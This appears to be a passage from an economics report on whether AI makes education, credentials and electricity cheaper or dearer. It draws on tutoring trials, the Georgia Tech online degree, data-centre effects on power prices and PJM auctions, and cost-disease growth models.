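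Wang and colleagues found no significant gain in end-of-year maths scores, though the trial lasted only two months and pupils often switched between tutors with and without the tool. The tool saved no tutoring time. It might still lower costs by letting companies hire less experienced tutors at lower pay, which would help buyers of tutoring at the expense of experienced tutors.

A small British trial came closer to saving labour. Google and the maths platform Eedi had an AI model write the tutor's messages to 165 pupils, and expert tutors checked each one before sending it. Pupils did at least as well as with human tutors alone. If one person can check several conversations at once, the cost per pupil falls. For now, NSSA's *Research on AI Tutoring*, a Stanford guide for schools, recommends AI that supports tutors over AI that replaces them.

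AI has saved classroom teachers little time. Walker and colleagues report two trials. In one, science teachers in England who used ChatGPT to prepare lessons saved 25 minutes a week, which is nearly a third of their preparation time but less than 1% of a 50-hour week. In the other, researchers gave 193 teachers in Türkiye a chatbot for planning and other tasks, and the teachers mostly used its materials with few changes. Their students became less motivated, and average exam scores did not improve.

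Some AI systems improve results without extra work for teachers. In a five-month programming course for 770 Taiwanese high-school students, everyone had the same AI tutor, but for some students, software chose the order of exercises based on how they were working. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung et al., 2026) found that this raised scores on a written exam by 0.15 standard deviations. Teaching time did not increase, so the same teaching budget bought more learning. A price index for education would probably not show this gain, because fees did not change.

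### When AI does the work instead

AI can also make education worse at the same price. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye who practised maths with or without AI. Students who used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but when they later took an exam without the chatbot, their grades were 17% lower. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice grades by 127% and removed most of the harm to exam grades, but the students who used it still did not clearly learn more than those without AI.

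Ordinary chatbots do not always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI. That group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest on a test without AI right afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. The gain lasted for students who had asked the AI to explain things but faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, though, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways.

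The best result from universities comes from a trial of AI tools that instructors designed themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics courses. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using AI immediately or a term later. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and role-plays with simulated clients. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. A few instructors noticed fewer emails or visits to office hours. But every class kept its instructor, who also had to design and adjust the tools, so teaching improved without becoming cheaper.

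### How much is known, and who may use it

Research on AI in education is growing fast, but little of it is strong. Walker and colleagues judged that 52 of the 1,686 papers in Stanford's collection gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added in the latest round, 201 used random assignment or a carefully chosen comparison group, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. Only five of the studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and none of the 52 showed whether gains last. The reviewers classified results by their effect on learning and wellbeing and had no category for cost.

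AI seems to help more when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but neither use helps consistently. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week report on the review, notes that almost all the promising uses came with caveats. Papers that average the results of many earlier studies need particularly careful reading. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 such papers. All were favourable to AI, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

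In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, without waiting for better evidence. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. An administrator in another district told LA School Report that extra help for struggling pupils there has to come from a human teacher. Given the Turkish result, restricting ordinary chatbots is reasonable, but a broad ban also stops schools from testing tutors that withhold answers. Families can still use AI at home, where the children most likely to benefit are those whose parents make sure they use it properly.

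### A degree that did become cheap

In January 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), a highly ranked public university in Atlanta, opened an online master's degree in computer science for about $7,000. Students from other states paid around $45,000 for the same degree on campus. Nothing on the diploma shows that a student studied online. The online degree started with a few hundred students and now has well over 10,000 enrolled. It still costs about $7,000, so its price has fallen considerably after adjusting for inflation.

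Most of the saving came from scale. If a course costs $300,000 to record and 1,000 students a year take it for five years, the recordings cost $60 per student. Software marks much of the programming work, and hundreds of part-time teaching assistants answer questions and mark the rest. AI contributed little to the low price, which Georgia Tech set long before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. In 2016 the computer scientist Ashok Goel added an AI assistant called Jill Watson to his course's online forum, where it answered routine questions. Better versions could now reduce the need for human assistants, but fees are already so low that this would save each student at most a few thousand dollars.

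The economists Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais found that the typical campus applicant was a 24-year-old from abroad who had recently finished a first degree, while the typical online applicant was a 34-year-old American with a job. Hardly anyone applied to both. In the first year, staff read applications in order of undergraduate grades until they had filled the places, which let the economists compare people just above and just below the cutoff. Those just below it rarely enrolled in any other degree. The economists estimated that this one programme would raise the number of Americans earning computer science master's degrees by about 7% a year.

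The programme therefore gave a large benefit to people who would otherwise not have earned the degree, but it took few students from other universities, so those universities had little reason to cut prices. Its students are also unusual because they already have a first degree and usually a job, and can study alone in the evenings. Many 18-year-olds would struggle to study this way, and they also want to live among other students. Computer science suits the format better than nursing or chemistry because students can do nearly all the practical work on a laptop.

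Universities that copied the format often kept the price high. Many paid outside companies about half of the tuition to recruit students and run their online courses. Georgia Tech needed much less marketing because its reputation attracted applicants. Student loans also make it easier to charge more for a degree.

There has still been some competition. The University of Texas at Austin sells a similar online degree for about $10,000. The University of Illinois launched an online MBA for about $22,000 in 2016, and three years later announced that it would close its full-time campus MBA. David Deming, Claudia Goldin and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2013 American colleges with more online students charged somewhat lower tuition. Cheap online degrees seem to put much more pressure on the price of professional courses for working adults than on the price of a first degree on campus.

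### Can learning be cheap while credentials stay expensive?

Part of a degree's value may come from what it shows about its holder. The economist Michael Spence set out this theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot directly see how able applicants are, but if a degree is harder for less able people to get, having one signals ability, and it could do so even if students learned nothing useful.

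Suppose a degree leads to extra pay worth $100,000 and costs $50,000 in tuition. An able student finds the work easy and would do it for $20,000, while a weaker student would want $70,000. The able student gains $30,000 by enrolling, and the weaker one would lose $20,000. Only the able student enrols, so employers are right to pay graduates more. Now suppose tuition falls to $7,000. The weaker student would gain $23,000, so both enrol, the degree no longer distinguishes them, and employers stop paying extra for it. Able students then look for a more demanding credential.

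A university can cut its price without devaluing its degree if it keeps its exams hard. Georgia Tech did this by admitting many applicants and holding them to campus standards, so a student who cannot do the work does not graduate. AI makes this harder because students can now have software do their coursework. Supervised exams solve much of the problem, but they cost more to run than take-home assignments.

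Economists disagree about how much of the return to education comes from signalling. In *The Case Against Education* (2018), Bryan Caplan puts it at around 80%. He points out that finishing the last year of a degree raises pay much more than finishing an earlier year, although students probably do not learn much more in it. But people who finish also differ from people who drop out. Damon Clark and Paco Martorell addressed this problem by comparing Texan high-school students who had just passed or just failed their final exams. Those who got the diploma earned hardly any more than those who did not. Gaurab Aryal, Manudeep Bhuller and Fabian Lange used changes in Norway's school-leaving age to estimate that signalling explains about 30% of the return to schooling and higher productivity about 70%.

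Caplan's figure is probably too high, though neither the Texan nor the Norwegian study is about university degrees. A lower share for signalling strengthens the case for cheap learning, but someone who learns accounting from a free AI tutor may be as productive as a graduate and still not get an interview.

Selective universities pose a different problem because a place at one is partly a positional good, meaning that people value it for how it compares with what others have. Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman found that attending one of twelve elite private American colleges instead of a leading public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by about half, but did little for average earnings. If AI tutors help every applicant score higher, these colleges will still have the same number of places unless they expand.

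Cheap tutoring could then make competition for university places harder without changing who wins. South Korean families spent about 29 trillion won (around $20 billion) on private tuition in 2024, much of it to help their children compete for those places. Free AI tutors would help poorer families catch up, but richer families might respond by paying for something AI does not offer, and children from both groups might spend even more evenings studying. Georgia Tech admitted thousands more students online without ruining its reputation, so the shortage of places at respected universities is partly a choice. However, its online students wanted skills and promotion, and few of them would have paid extra for a more exclusive class.

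### Other proof of skill

Employers could reduce the need for expensive degrees by accepting other evidence of what people can do. Testing people separately from teaching them is an old idea. From 1858, the University of London let people take its degree exams wherever they had studied. In the United States, College-Level Examination Program (CLEP) exams cost about $100 each and can replace some introductory courses, which often cost more than $1,000. An AI tutor could make these exams much easier to prepare for. But each college decides which exams to accept and how many, and it loses tuition whenever a student uses one to skip a course.

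Many employers say they no longer require degrees, but their hiring has changed much less. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School found in 2024 that the number of roles for which employers dropped a degree requirement had risen almost fourfold since 2014. They estimated that dropping the requirement changed the outcome of fewer than one in 700 hires in 2023. Nearly half of the companies they studied had changed their job advertisements but not whom they hired. When a degree is optional, a cautious manager can still prefer a candidate who has one.

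AI may make it cheaper to assess people directly. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran an experiment in which either an AI or a human recruiter interviewed about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Human recruiters made all the final decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and more of them were still in the job a month later. This is encouraging for jobs in which a short conversation shows most of the relevant skills, but engineers and managers are harder to assess that way.

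AI can also make other evidence of a worker's ability less reliable. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied a website where freelancers apply for coding work. Before ChatGPT, a carefully tailored application was a good sign that the worker would do the job well, but it became a much weaker one once AI could write such applications in seconds. The economists estimated that if written applications carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers who can no longer trust written applications may rely more on degrees, at least until they have better tests. Most American states require a degree for medicine, law and school teaching, so employers in those fields could not accept other evidence instead.

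## Does AI make energy cheaper or dearer?

Electricity companies spend most of their money on equipment and fuel, unlike hospitals and schools, which spend most of theirs on people. American electricity companies employ about 400,000 people. If each costs $175,000 a year in pay and benefits, that comes to $70 billion, or about 13% of the roughly $550 billion that customers pay for electricity. Cost disease is therefore a smaller problem in electricity, but replacing staff with AI would also save little. The price depends mainly on the cost of fuel, power plants and wires, and on how long it takes to get permission to build the plants and wires. AI might lower some of those costs. Meanwhile, its data centres need a great deal of electricity.

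### Why solar panels became cheap

A learning curve describes how the cost of a product falls as manufacturers make more of it. In its usual form, cost drops by the same percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total amount ever produced doubles. With a learning rate of *r*:

*cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ*

In 2010 solar panels cost about $2 per watt, and the world had installed about 40 gigawatts (GW) of them. One GW is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. By 2025 the total had passed 2,560 GW, which is six doublings. The long-run learning rate for solar panels is about 20%, so the formula predicts a price of $2 × 0.8⁶, or 52 cents. The actual world price was about 10 cents, partly because Chinese factories could make far more panels than customers were buying. Battery prices also fell. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average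 price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage in 2025, compared with more than $1,000 in 2010.

Learning curves are patterns in past data, and economists disagree about how much of the fall in costs comes from experience itself. Research, cheaper materials and larger factories also lower costs, and some of the growth in sales is a result of falling prices rather than a cause. The curves fit best for small, identical products that factories make by the million.

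They also apply only to the panels. An American household pays about $3 per watt for a rooftop system, and the panels account for only about a tenth of that. Australian households pay less than half as much for a system, mainly because selling, approving and installing it costs less there.

### Why nuclear plants and grids became dearer

Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. France's Flamanville 3 reactor cost about four times its original budget and took 12 years longer than planned. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of the same design. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. South Korea avoided this for decades by building standard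 designs one after another with experienced crews, so the problem lies in how reactors are built. Western reactors are huge projects, built so rarely that builders have little chance to learn from the last one.

According to the US Energy Information Administration, large American utilities spent 24% less on producing electricity in 2023 than in 2003, after inflation. But over the same period, their yearly investment in local distribution rose by 160% and their investment in long-distance transmission nearly tripled. Much of the money went on replacing old equipment or protecting lines from storms and fires. A new long-distance line may also need agreements with hundreds of landowners and approval from several states, which can take a decade.

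### What a household's bill pays for

The average American home used about 865 kWh of electricity a month in 2025 at about 17.3 cents per kWh, for a monthly bill of $150. The table shows roughly what the bill pays for, though the split varies a lot between states.

| Part of the bill | Monthly cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $80 | Power plants and their fuel |
| Transmission | $20 | High-voltage lines over long distances |
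| Distribution | $50 | Local wires, transformers, meters and billing |

If the cost of generation halved, the bill would fall by $40, or 27%. If generation were free, the household would still pay $70 a month.

Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) attributes the low energy prices of the 2010s largely to cheap natural gas from fracking. Between 2021 and 2025, extreme weather and growing gas exports made gas prices volatile, and utilities spent much more on distribution. Rhodium expects further exports to expose American buyers even more to world gas prices by 2030.

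These pressures did not make electricity more expensive everywhere. According to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), average American electricity prices rose by 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, about as fast as core consumer prices. The largest increases were in the Northeast and on the West Coast. Prices in California rose by nearly 40%, mostly because of wildfire costs. In 2025, household electricity prices rose by about 5% nationally, nearly twice as fast as consumer prices overall.

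### The capacity auctions in PJM

The clearest evidence that data centres have raised costs comes from PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, which serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power plants sell a promise to be available when demand peaks. This payment for capacity is separate from the payment for the electricity itself. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results:

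| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

A home that draws 2.5 kilowatts when demand peaks would pay about $2 a month for capacity at the 2024 auction price and about $25 at the 2028 price. The increase is smaller for customers whose utility owns power plants or buys under long contracts, because those arrangements shield them from the auction price.

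PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's total, or 38%, to data centres, BTW Media reported. That would be about $9 of the home's $25. Over the last four auctions, its estimate is $29.4 billion, or 46%. For earlier auctions, the monitor compared the results with what they would have been without existing and forecast data centres, so customers are already paying for some that nobody has built yet. Other causes include the closure of old plants and PJM's decision in 2025 to give many gas plants less credit for reliability.

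The price would be even higher without the cap PJM introduced after the first jump. Power Magazine put the uncapped price in the latest auction at $554.72. At that price, the same home would pay about $42 a month.

High prices have brought in very few of the new power plants they should attract. The latest auction drew only about 525 megawatts of new supply, Utility Dive reported, and left PJM 6,800 megawatts short of its reserve target. PJM held the auction 23 months before the year it covers, which is too late to start planning a gas plant, and buyers can wait up to seven years for a gas turbine. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors do not know how many data centres will be built or how PJM will next change its rules. The cap may also deter investors, as PJM acknowledges. For now, most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing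 plants.

### How added demand raises the price for everyone

The price of the electricity itself can rise in much the same way. In most American wholesale markets, every plant receives the price charged by the most expensive plant needed at that moment. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), all from plants that charge $30 per MWh, so it pays $3,000. A data centre then needs another 10 MWh, and the only spare plant charges $50 per MWh. The price rises to $50 for everyone, so the town now pays $5,000 for the same 100 MWh. The cheaper plants cost no more to run than before, so their owners keep the extra $2,000.

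In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled how data centres affect wholesale electricity prices across the United States, hour by hour and plant by plant. They estimate that data centres had raised these prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025 and by 15% in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else. About half of the increase in payments to generators was a transfer to plants that would have run anyway. If a third of a $150 monthly household bill follows wholesale prices, a 6.9% rise adds about $3.50.

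Kay and colleagues expect the national effect to reach 12.3% by 2028. In March, they had projected increases of 20% to 50%, using a model in which regions could not respond by trading more power with each other. Their October revision added that trade, which spreads the cost to regions with few data centres. The large change shows how much such forecasts depend on the model.

AI companies have little reason to use less electricity when its price rises. A 1 GW AI data centre costs around $50 billion, mostly for chips that last perhaps six years, so the equipment costs more than $8 billion a year. Electricity at $70 per MWh costs about $600 million a year. Doubling the power price would add about 7% to these annual costs, while a poor household facing the same increase might have to turn off the heating.

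### How added demand can lower bills

A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers can share them. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on wires and plants and sells 10 billion kWh. The fixed cost is 10 cents per kWh, and if fuel adds, say, 5 cents, the price is 15 cents. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kWh at the same rate as other customers. If serving it requires $100 million a year of new equipment, the fixed cost becomes $1.1 billion spread over 12 billion kWh, and the price falls to about 14.2 cents. If the equipment costs $400 million a year, the price rises to about 16.7 cents. The data centre makes electricity cheaper for everyone else if the equipment costs less than $200 million a year, provided the fuel cost per kWh stays the same.

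Watten and colleagues estimate that between 2015 and 2024, a doubling of a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5%. Comparing states directly could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. The economists therefore used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways, so the plan helps predict where companies build data centres. The economists argue that it has no other link to today's electricity prices once they account for population and the size of each state's economy.

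Because the map never changes, this method cannot fully control for permanent differences between states. Ordinary comparisons in the same paper found an effect close to zero. The method's own estimate was half as large when limited to 2019 to 2024. Two of the three economists work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities. The data end before June 2025, when PJM's higher capacity prices began to reach bills.

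In *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026) found the opposite for the years since the AI boom began. They matched data centres to individual utilities' service areas. Ten more data centres raised local prices by 13%, and a single very large one raised them by 4%, with households affected more than businesses. The effect seemed smaller in areas with surplus energy.

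The two studies conflict less than their headlines do. Both predict that new demand is cheap to serve when there is spare capacity, and there was much more spare capacity in 2015 than in 2026. Data centres probably did little to raise most American households' bills before 2025, and may have lowered some. They now almost certainly raise bills in PJM, and probably do so wherever demand grows faster than companies can build capacity. The consultancy ICF expects growing demand to raise monthly utility bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak, 2026).

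### Making data centres pay

State regulators' main response has been the large-load tariff, which sets special terms for very big customers. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Riu and Shah, 2026), a report funded by a data-centre trade group, counts at least 38 such tariffs since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 or 2026. They typically require long contracts and a minimum monthly bill, so that other customers are not left paying for a substation if a data centre closes or uses less power than planned. In Ohio, the utility AEP requires new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. After the rule took effect in 2025, requests for connections fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the earlier requests were evidently speculative, and dropping them spares customers from paying for unneeded equipment.

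In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation and to pay for the infrastructure that delivers their power (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). Nearly 200 more signatories, including utilities and governors, joined in July. The pledge is voluntary, and Boak reported that it was unclear whether consumers would see genuine savings.

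The results announced so far are mostly projections. The White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) lists at least $1.4 billion over 15 years for customers of the Indiana utility NiSource, from contracts with Amazon and Alphabet. That is about $93 million a year, or nearly $200 for each of its roughly half a million electricity customers. It also cites a freeze on base rates in Georgia through 2029. Both would be real benefits, but NiSource's deal with Amazon and the original Georgia freeze date from 2025, before the pledge.

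Congress may make part of this compulsory. In September 2026 the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's principle that users of 100 megawatts or more should pay for the upgrades they cause, but wants the bill to cover factories as well as data centres. Analysts quoted in Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing.

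Making data centres pay for power lines solves only part of the problem. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if developers completed all 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas by 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October, or about $20 a month for a home using 1,200 kWh. Higher wholesale prices would cause 68% of the increase and transmission charges the other 32%. The increase would be 1.87 cents if data centres paid nothing towards shared transmission costs, and 0.92 cents if companies could build gas plants beside the data centres.

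In this model, adding supply in the right place helps households about three times as much as making data centres pay their share of transmission costs. The model probably overstates the total, because many announced projects will never open. But its results suggest that the promise to bring new generation is the most valuable part of the pledge, provided the plants add to supply, because a company that buys the output of an existing plant leaves less for everyone else. PJM's monitor makes a similar argument, and wants new data centres either to bring their own generation or to buy it separately under 15-year contracts.

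### Can AI lower the cost of energy?

AI has produced measured energy savings, mostly by running equipment better. In 2016 Google's DeepMind reported that its software had cut cooling energy in Google's data centres by up to 40%. Jerry Luo and colleagues later tested a similar system in two commercial buildings and found cooling savings of about 9% and 13%. If cooling is a fifth of a building's electricity use, a 13% saving on cooling lowers the electricity bill by less than 3%.

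Flexible data centres could save more, because grids have to be large enough for a few hours of extreme demand each year. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) commits the company to working with power companies to use less at such times, and describes systems that can take AI training offline at short notice. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, Arizona, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 chips by 25% for three hours without stopping important work. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new plants if those users cut back for the equivalent of 0.25% of the year. The Phoenix test measured an actual cut, but on a tiny scale, and the Duke estimate comes from a model that leaves out local bottlenecks in the grid. The savings also depend on companies being willing to switch off chips that cost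 far more than the electricity.

So far there are only forecasts of how AI will affect whole power systems. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that widely using AI to run power plants could save up to $110 billion a year worldwide by 2035, or about 3% of what the world spends on electricity. The agency also thought that AI and better sensors could let existing transmission lines carry up to 175 GW more. This might matter more than the savings at power plants, because new lines are slow to build.

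Hopes for much cheaper energy rest on new materials and reactors. In 2023 DeepMind's researchers predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, some of which might suit batteries or solar cells. But when the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of the structures, they found little evidence that these were both new and useful. AI has also controlled the hot plasma inside an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. Today's models are much stronger than the ones that produced these results and may well find better designs. But someone still has to build and test a reactor, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

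Faster permits could help sooner. OpenAI wants governments to use AI in environmental reviews, and says it is working with American national laboratories to make permitting faster and more accurate. Detailed reviews of large American projects typically take more than two years, and AI is good at drafting the documents they require. But much of the delay comes from negotiations, objections and lawsuits, and AI can help a project's opponents too. In Britain, a company called Objector already sells AI-written objections to planning applications. As with insurance claims, both sides could produce more paperwork without speeding up the decision, unless the law also limits how long a decision can take.

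### What cheap energy would do to other prices

Household energy takes only about 3% of an average American budget, but energy is also an input to everything else. If sellers pass on the whole saving:

*percentage fall in a product's price = energy's share of its cost × percentage fall in the price of energy*

The shares below are approximate and vary with local energy prices.

| Product | Energy's share of cost | Fall in price if energy halves |
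|---|---|---|
| Ammonia for fertiliser | 70% | 35% |
| Aluminium | 35% | 17% |
| Food bought by consumers | 4% | 2% |
| Hospital care | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| Schooling | 1–2% | Under 1% |

Even free electricity would hardly change the price of an operation or a year of school. Fertiliser would become much cheaper, but ammonia factories mostly use natural gas and would have to switch to electricity to benefit from cheap solar power.

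American businesses and governments buy energy worth roughly 3% of GDP. Halving its cost would therefore lower other prices by about 1.5% on average. A household that spends $80,000 a year would save about $1,200, close to what it would save from halving its own energy bill. Those savings would require cheaper diesel, jet fuel and gas as well as cheaper electricity.

Very cheap electricity could also make some new uses of it worthwhile. Producing 1,000 litres of fresh water from seawater takes about 3.5 kWh, so cutting the price of power from 10 cents per kWh to 5 saves about 17 cents. A typical American household would save less than $100 a year, but a farmer who irrigates with several million litres per hectare would save around $1,000 per hectare.

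## Does fast progress elsewhere make human services dearer still?

AI has so far taken over only some of the work in hospitals and schools, and people still do the rest. If AI speeds up other sectors much more, cost disease could make healthcare and education more expensive relative to other things, even while AI improves them. Suppose nurses and teachers serve no more people per hour than they do now. If productivity elsewhere grows by 2% a year, the relative price of their work rises by 22% in ten years. If AI raises that growth to 5% a year, the increase is 63%.

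### Cheap air conditioners and expensive repairs

Danco (2025) gives an example in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*. Data centres need cooling, so the AI boom creates a lot of work for the technicians who install it. A technician who can earn $150 an hour at a data centre will not repair a home air conditioner for less. If the technician used to charge $75 an hour, the bill for a two-hour repair doubles from $150 to $300. Meanwhile, factories keep finding cheaper ways to make new air conditioners. Some people who would have become plumbers train as cooling technicians instead, so plumbing becomes more expensive too. Danco expects even dog walkers to charge more.

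The essay appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder blames regulation for much the same pattern of prices. Danco explains the pattern without regulation, but predicts that regulation will add to the problem because governments that want to protect jobs will require a person to carry out or approve certain steps even when AI could do them.

A small amount of human work could then make a whole service expensive. Danco quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who speculated that if AI did 99% of a radiologist's job, the few people trained to do the last 1% could charge a great deal, because nothing could go ahead without them. Their pay would collapse once AI could do that part too. This is possible, but a radiologist who has to do only 1% of the job can handle up to a hundred times as many scans. Unless demand for scans grew nearly as much, there would be far too many radiologists,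 and their pay would fall long before AI could do the last 1%.

The repair bill example also depends on how easily people change jobs. A cooling technician can move from houses to data centres within weeks, but a nurse could not switch to data-centre work that quickly. Nurses' pay would rise more slowly, as hospitals found it harder to recruit school leavers with better offers. Healthcare also employs around 18 million Americans, far more than data-centre construction could, so AI would have to raise pay across the whole economy to make nursing much more expensive.

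### Weak links

Some economists think cost disease could limit how fast AI makes economies grow. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) argues that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Farming became vastly more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, because people did not want vastly more food. If AI has the same effect on software and office work, a growing share of spending will go to whatever AI has not improved. The paper accepts that growth could still explode if AI automated every task in producing both goods and new ideas.

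Later research calls the tasks that are hardest to improve weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat every task as essential, so that more of one can only partly make up for too little of another. A simple version has two kinds of task, computer work and hands-on work, which each account for half of costs at the start:

*output = 1 ÷ (0.5/x + 0.5/y)*

Here *x* is the amount of computer work and *y* the amount of hands-on work. Both start at 1, so output does too. If AI multiplies computer work by ten, output rises to only 1.82. With unlimited computer work, output reaches 2 and then grows only as fast as hands-on work does, so a 10% improvement in hands-on work raises it to 2.2. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so by the same formula an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

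The result depends on how easily people can replace one kind of work with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the formula above. If it were higher than one, unlimited computer work would allow unlimited output, even with no hands-on work. That seems unlikely for hospitals, where better record-keeping cannot replace surgery.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data and found that, since 1950, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the remaining tasks. If businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, multifactor productivity in the private sector would have grown 87% less by 2023. Better machines therefore helped most when they took over work that people used to do. If these trends continue, economic growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a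 year by 2075. If AI instead automates the whole economy as fast as the computer industry has been automated, growth in the model explodes, but not until around 2060.

These dates deserve little weight because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change. The explanation for the delay is more convincing than the estimates of its length. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, so the largest gains come late.

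Coey (2025) points out that AI could transform many industries and greatly raise living standards even if cost disease kept measured growth low. Coey thinks the important question is how much AI will raise productivity in each sector. That is clearly right for the price of healthcare and education, because a forecast of fast growth could mean cheaper care if hospitals' productivity also rises quickly, or more expensive care if it doesn't.

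### How pay and automation set the cost of a service

In most of Europe, taxes pay for nearly all healthcare and schooling, so a rise in their cost would reach people as higher taxes, larger deficits, longer waiting lists or bigger classes. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled what AI might do to these public budgets. They divide the economy into public services and a market sector. Public services here means healthcare, education, social work, public administration and defence. Each sector has many tasks, and machines, including AI, can do some of them. The cost of one unit of a service is:

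*unit cost = mˢ × w¹⁻ˢ*

Here *m* is the cost of a task when a machine does it, *w* is the cost when a worker does it, and *s* is the share of tasks that machines do. The formula is a weighted average of the two costs that multiplies them instead of adding them.

Suppose a task costs $16 by machine and $20 by hand, and machines do 20% of the tasks in a care service. One unit of care then costs $19.13. AI now makes the rest of the economy more productive and raises everyone's pay by 10%, so a task done by hand costs $22. The table shows how the cost of care changes.

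| Share of care tasks that machines do | Cost of one unit at the higher pay |
|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | $20.64 |
| 30% | $20.00 |
| 44% | $19.12 |
| 50% | $18.76 |

Machines have to take over more than twice as many tasks as before to keep care from becoming more expensive. If they take over only 50% more, the cost of care still rises by about 4.5%.

Public services can become relatively more expensive even when they automate as fast as the rest of the economy. They use more labour, so a general pay rise raises their costs more. Bastani and colleagues infer from national accounts that machines and other capital do about 54% of the tasks in the European Union's market sector and 22% in its public services.

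### What happens to European budgets

In the economists' main scenario, which they do not present as a forecast, machines take over another 5% of all market tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks. Each newly automated task costs 20% less at first. This is a large change by past standards, since workers' share of companies' income worldwide fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012.

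The effect on budgets depends on whether governments let public services grow as fast as people want or keep the number of operations, lessons and care hours unchanged. Bastani and colleagues treat the first as their main case. The table compares the two for the 27 EU countries combined. The last three rows are in percentage points of value added, a measure of output slightly smaller than GDP.

| | Services grow with demand | Services stay the same |
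|---|---|---|
| Output | +12% | +14% |
| Amount of public services | +11% | 0% |
| Effect of the smaller tax base on the deficit | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Effect of spending on services | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |

When services follow demand, nearly all of the increase in the deficit comes from the tax base. EU governments tax income from work at about 37% and income from capital at about 20%, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Automation moves about 4.5% of value added from workers to owners, and multiplying that share by the gap gives the 0.79 in the table. Tax revenue still rises, but more slowly than the economy.

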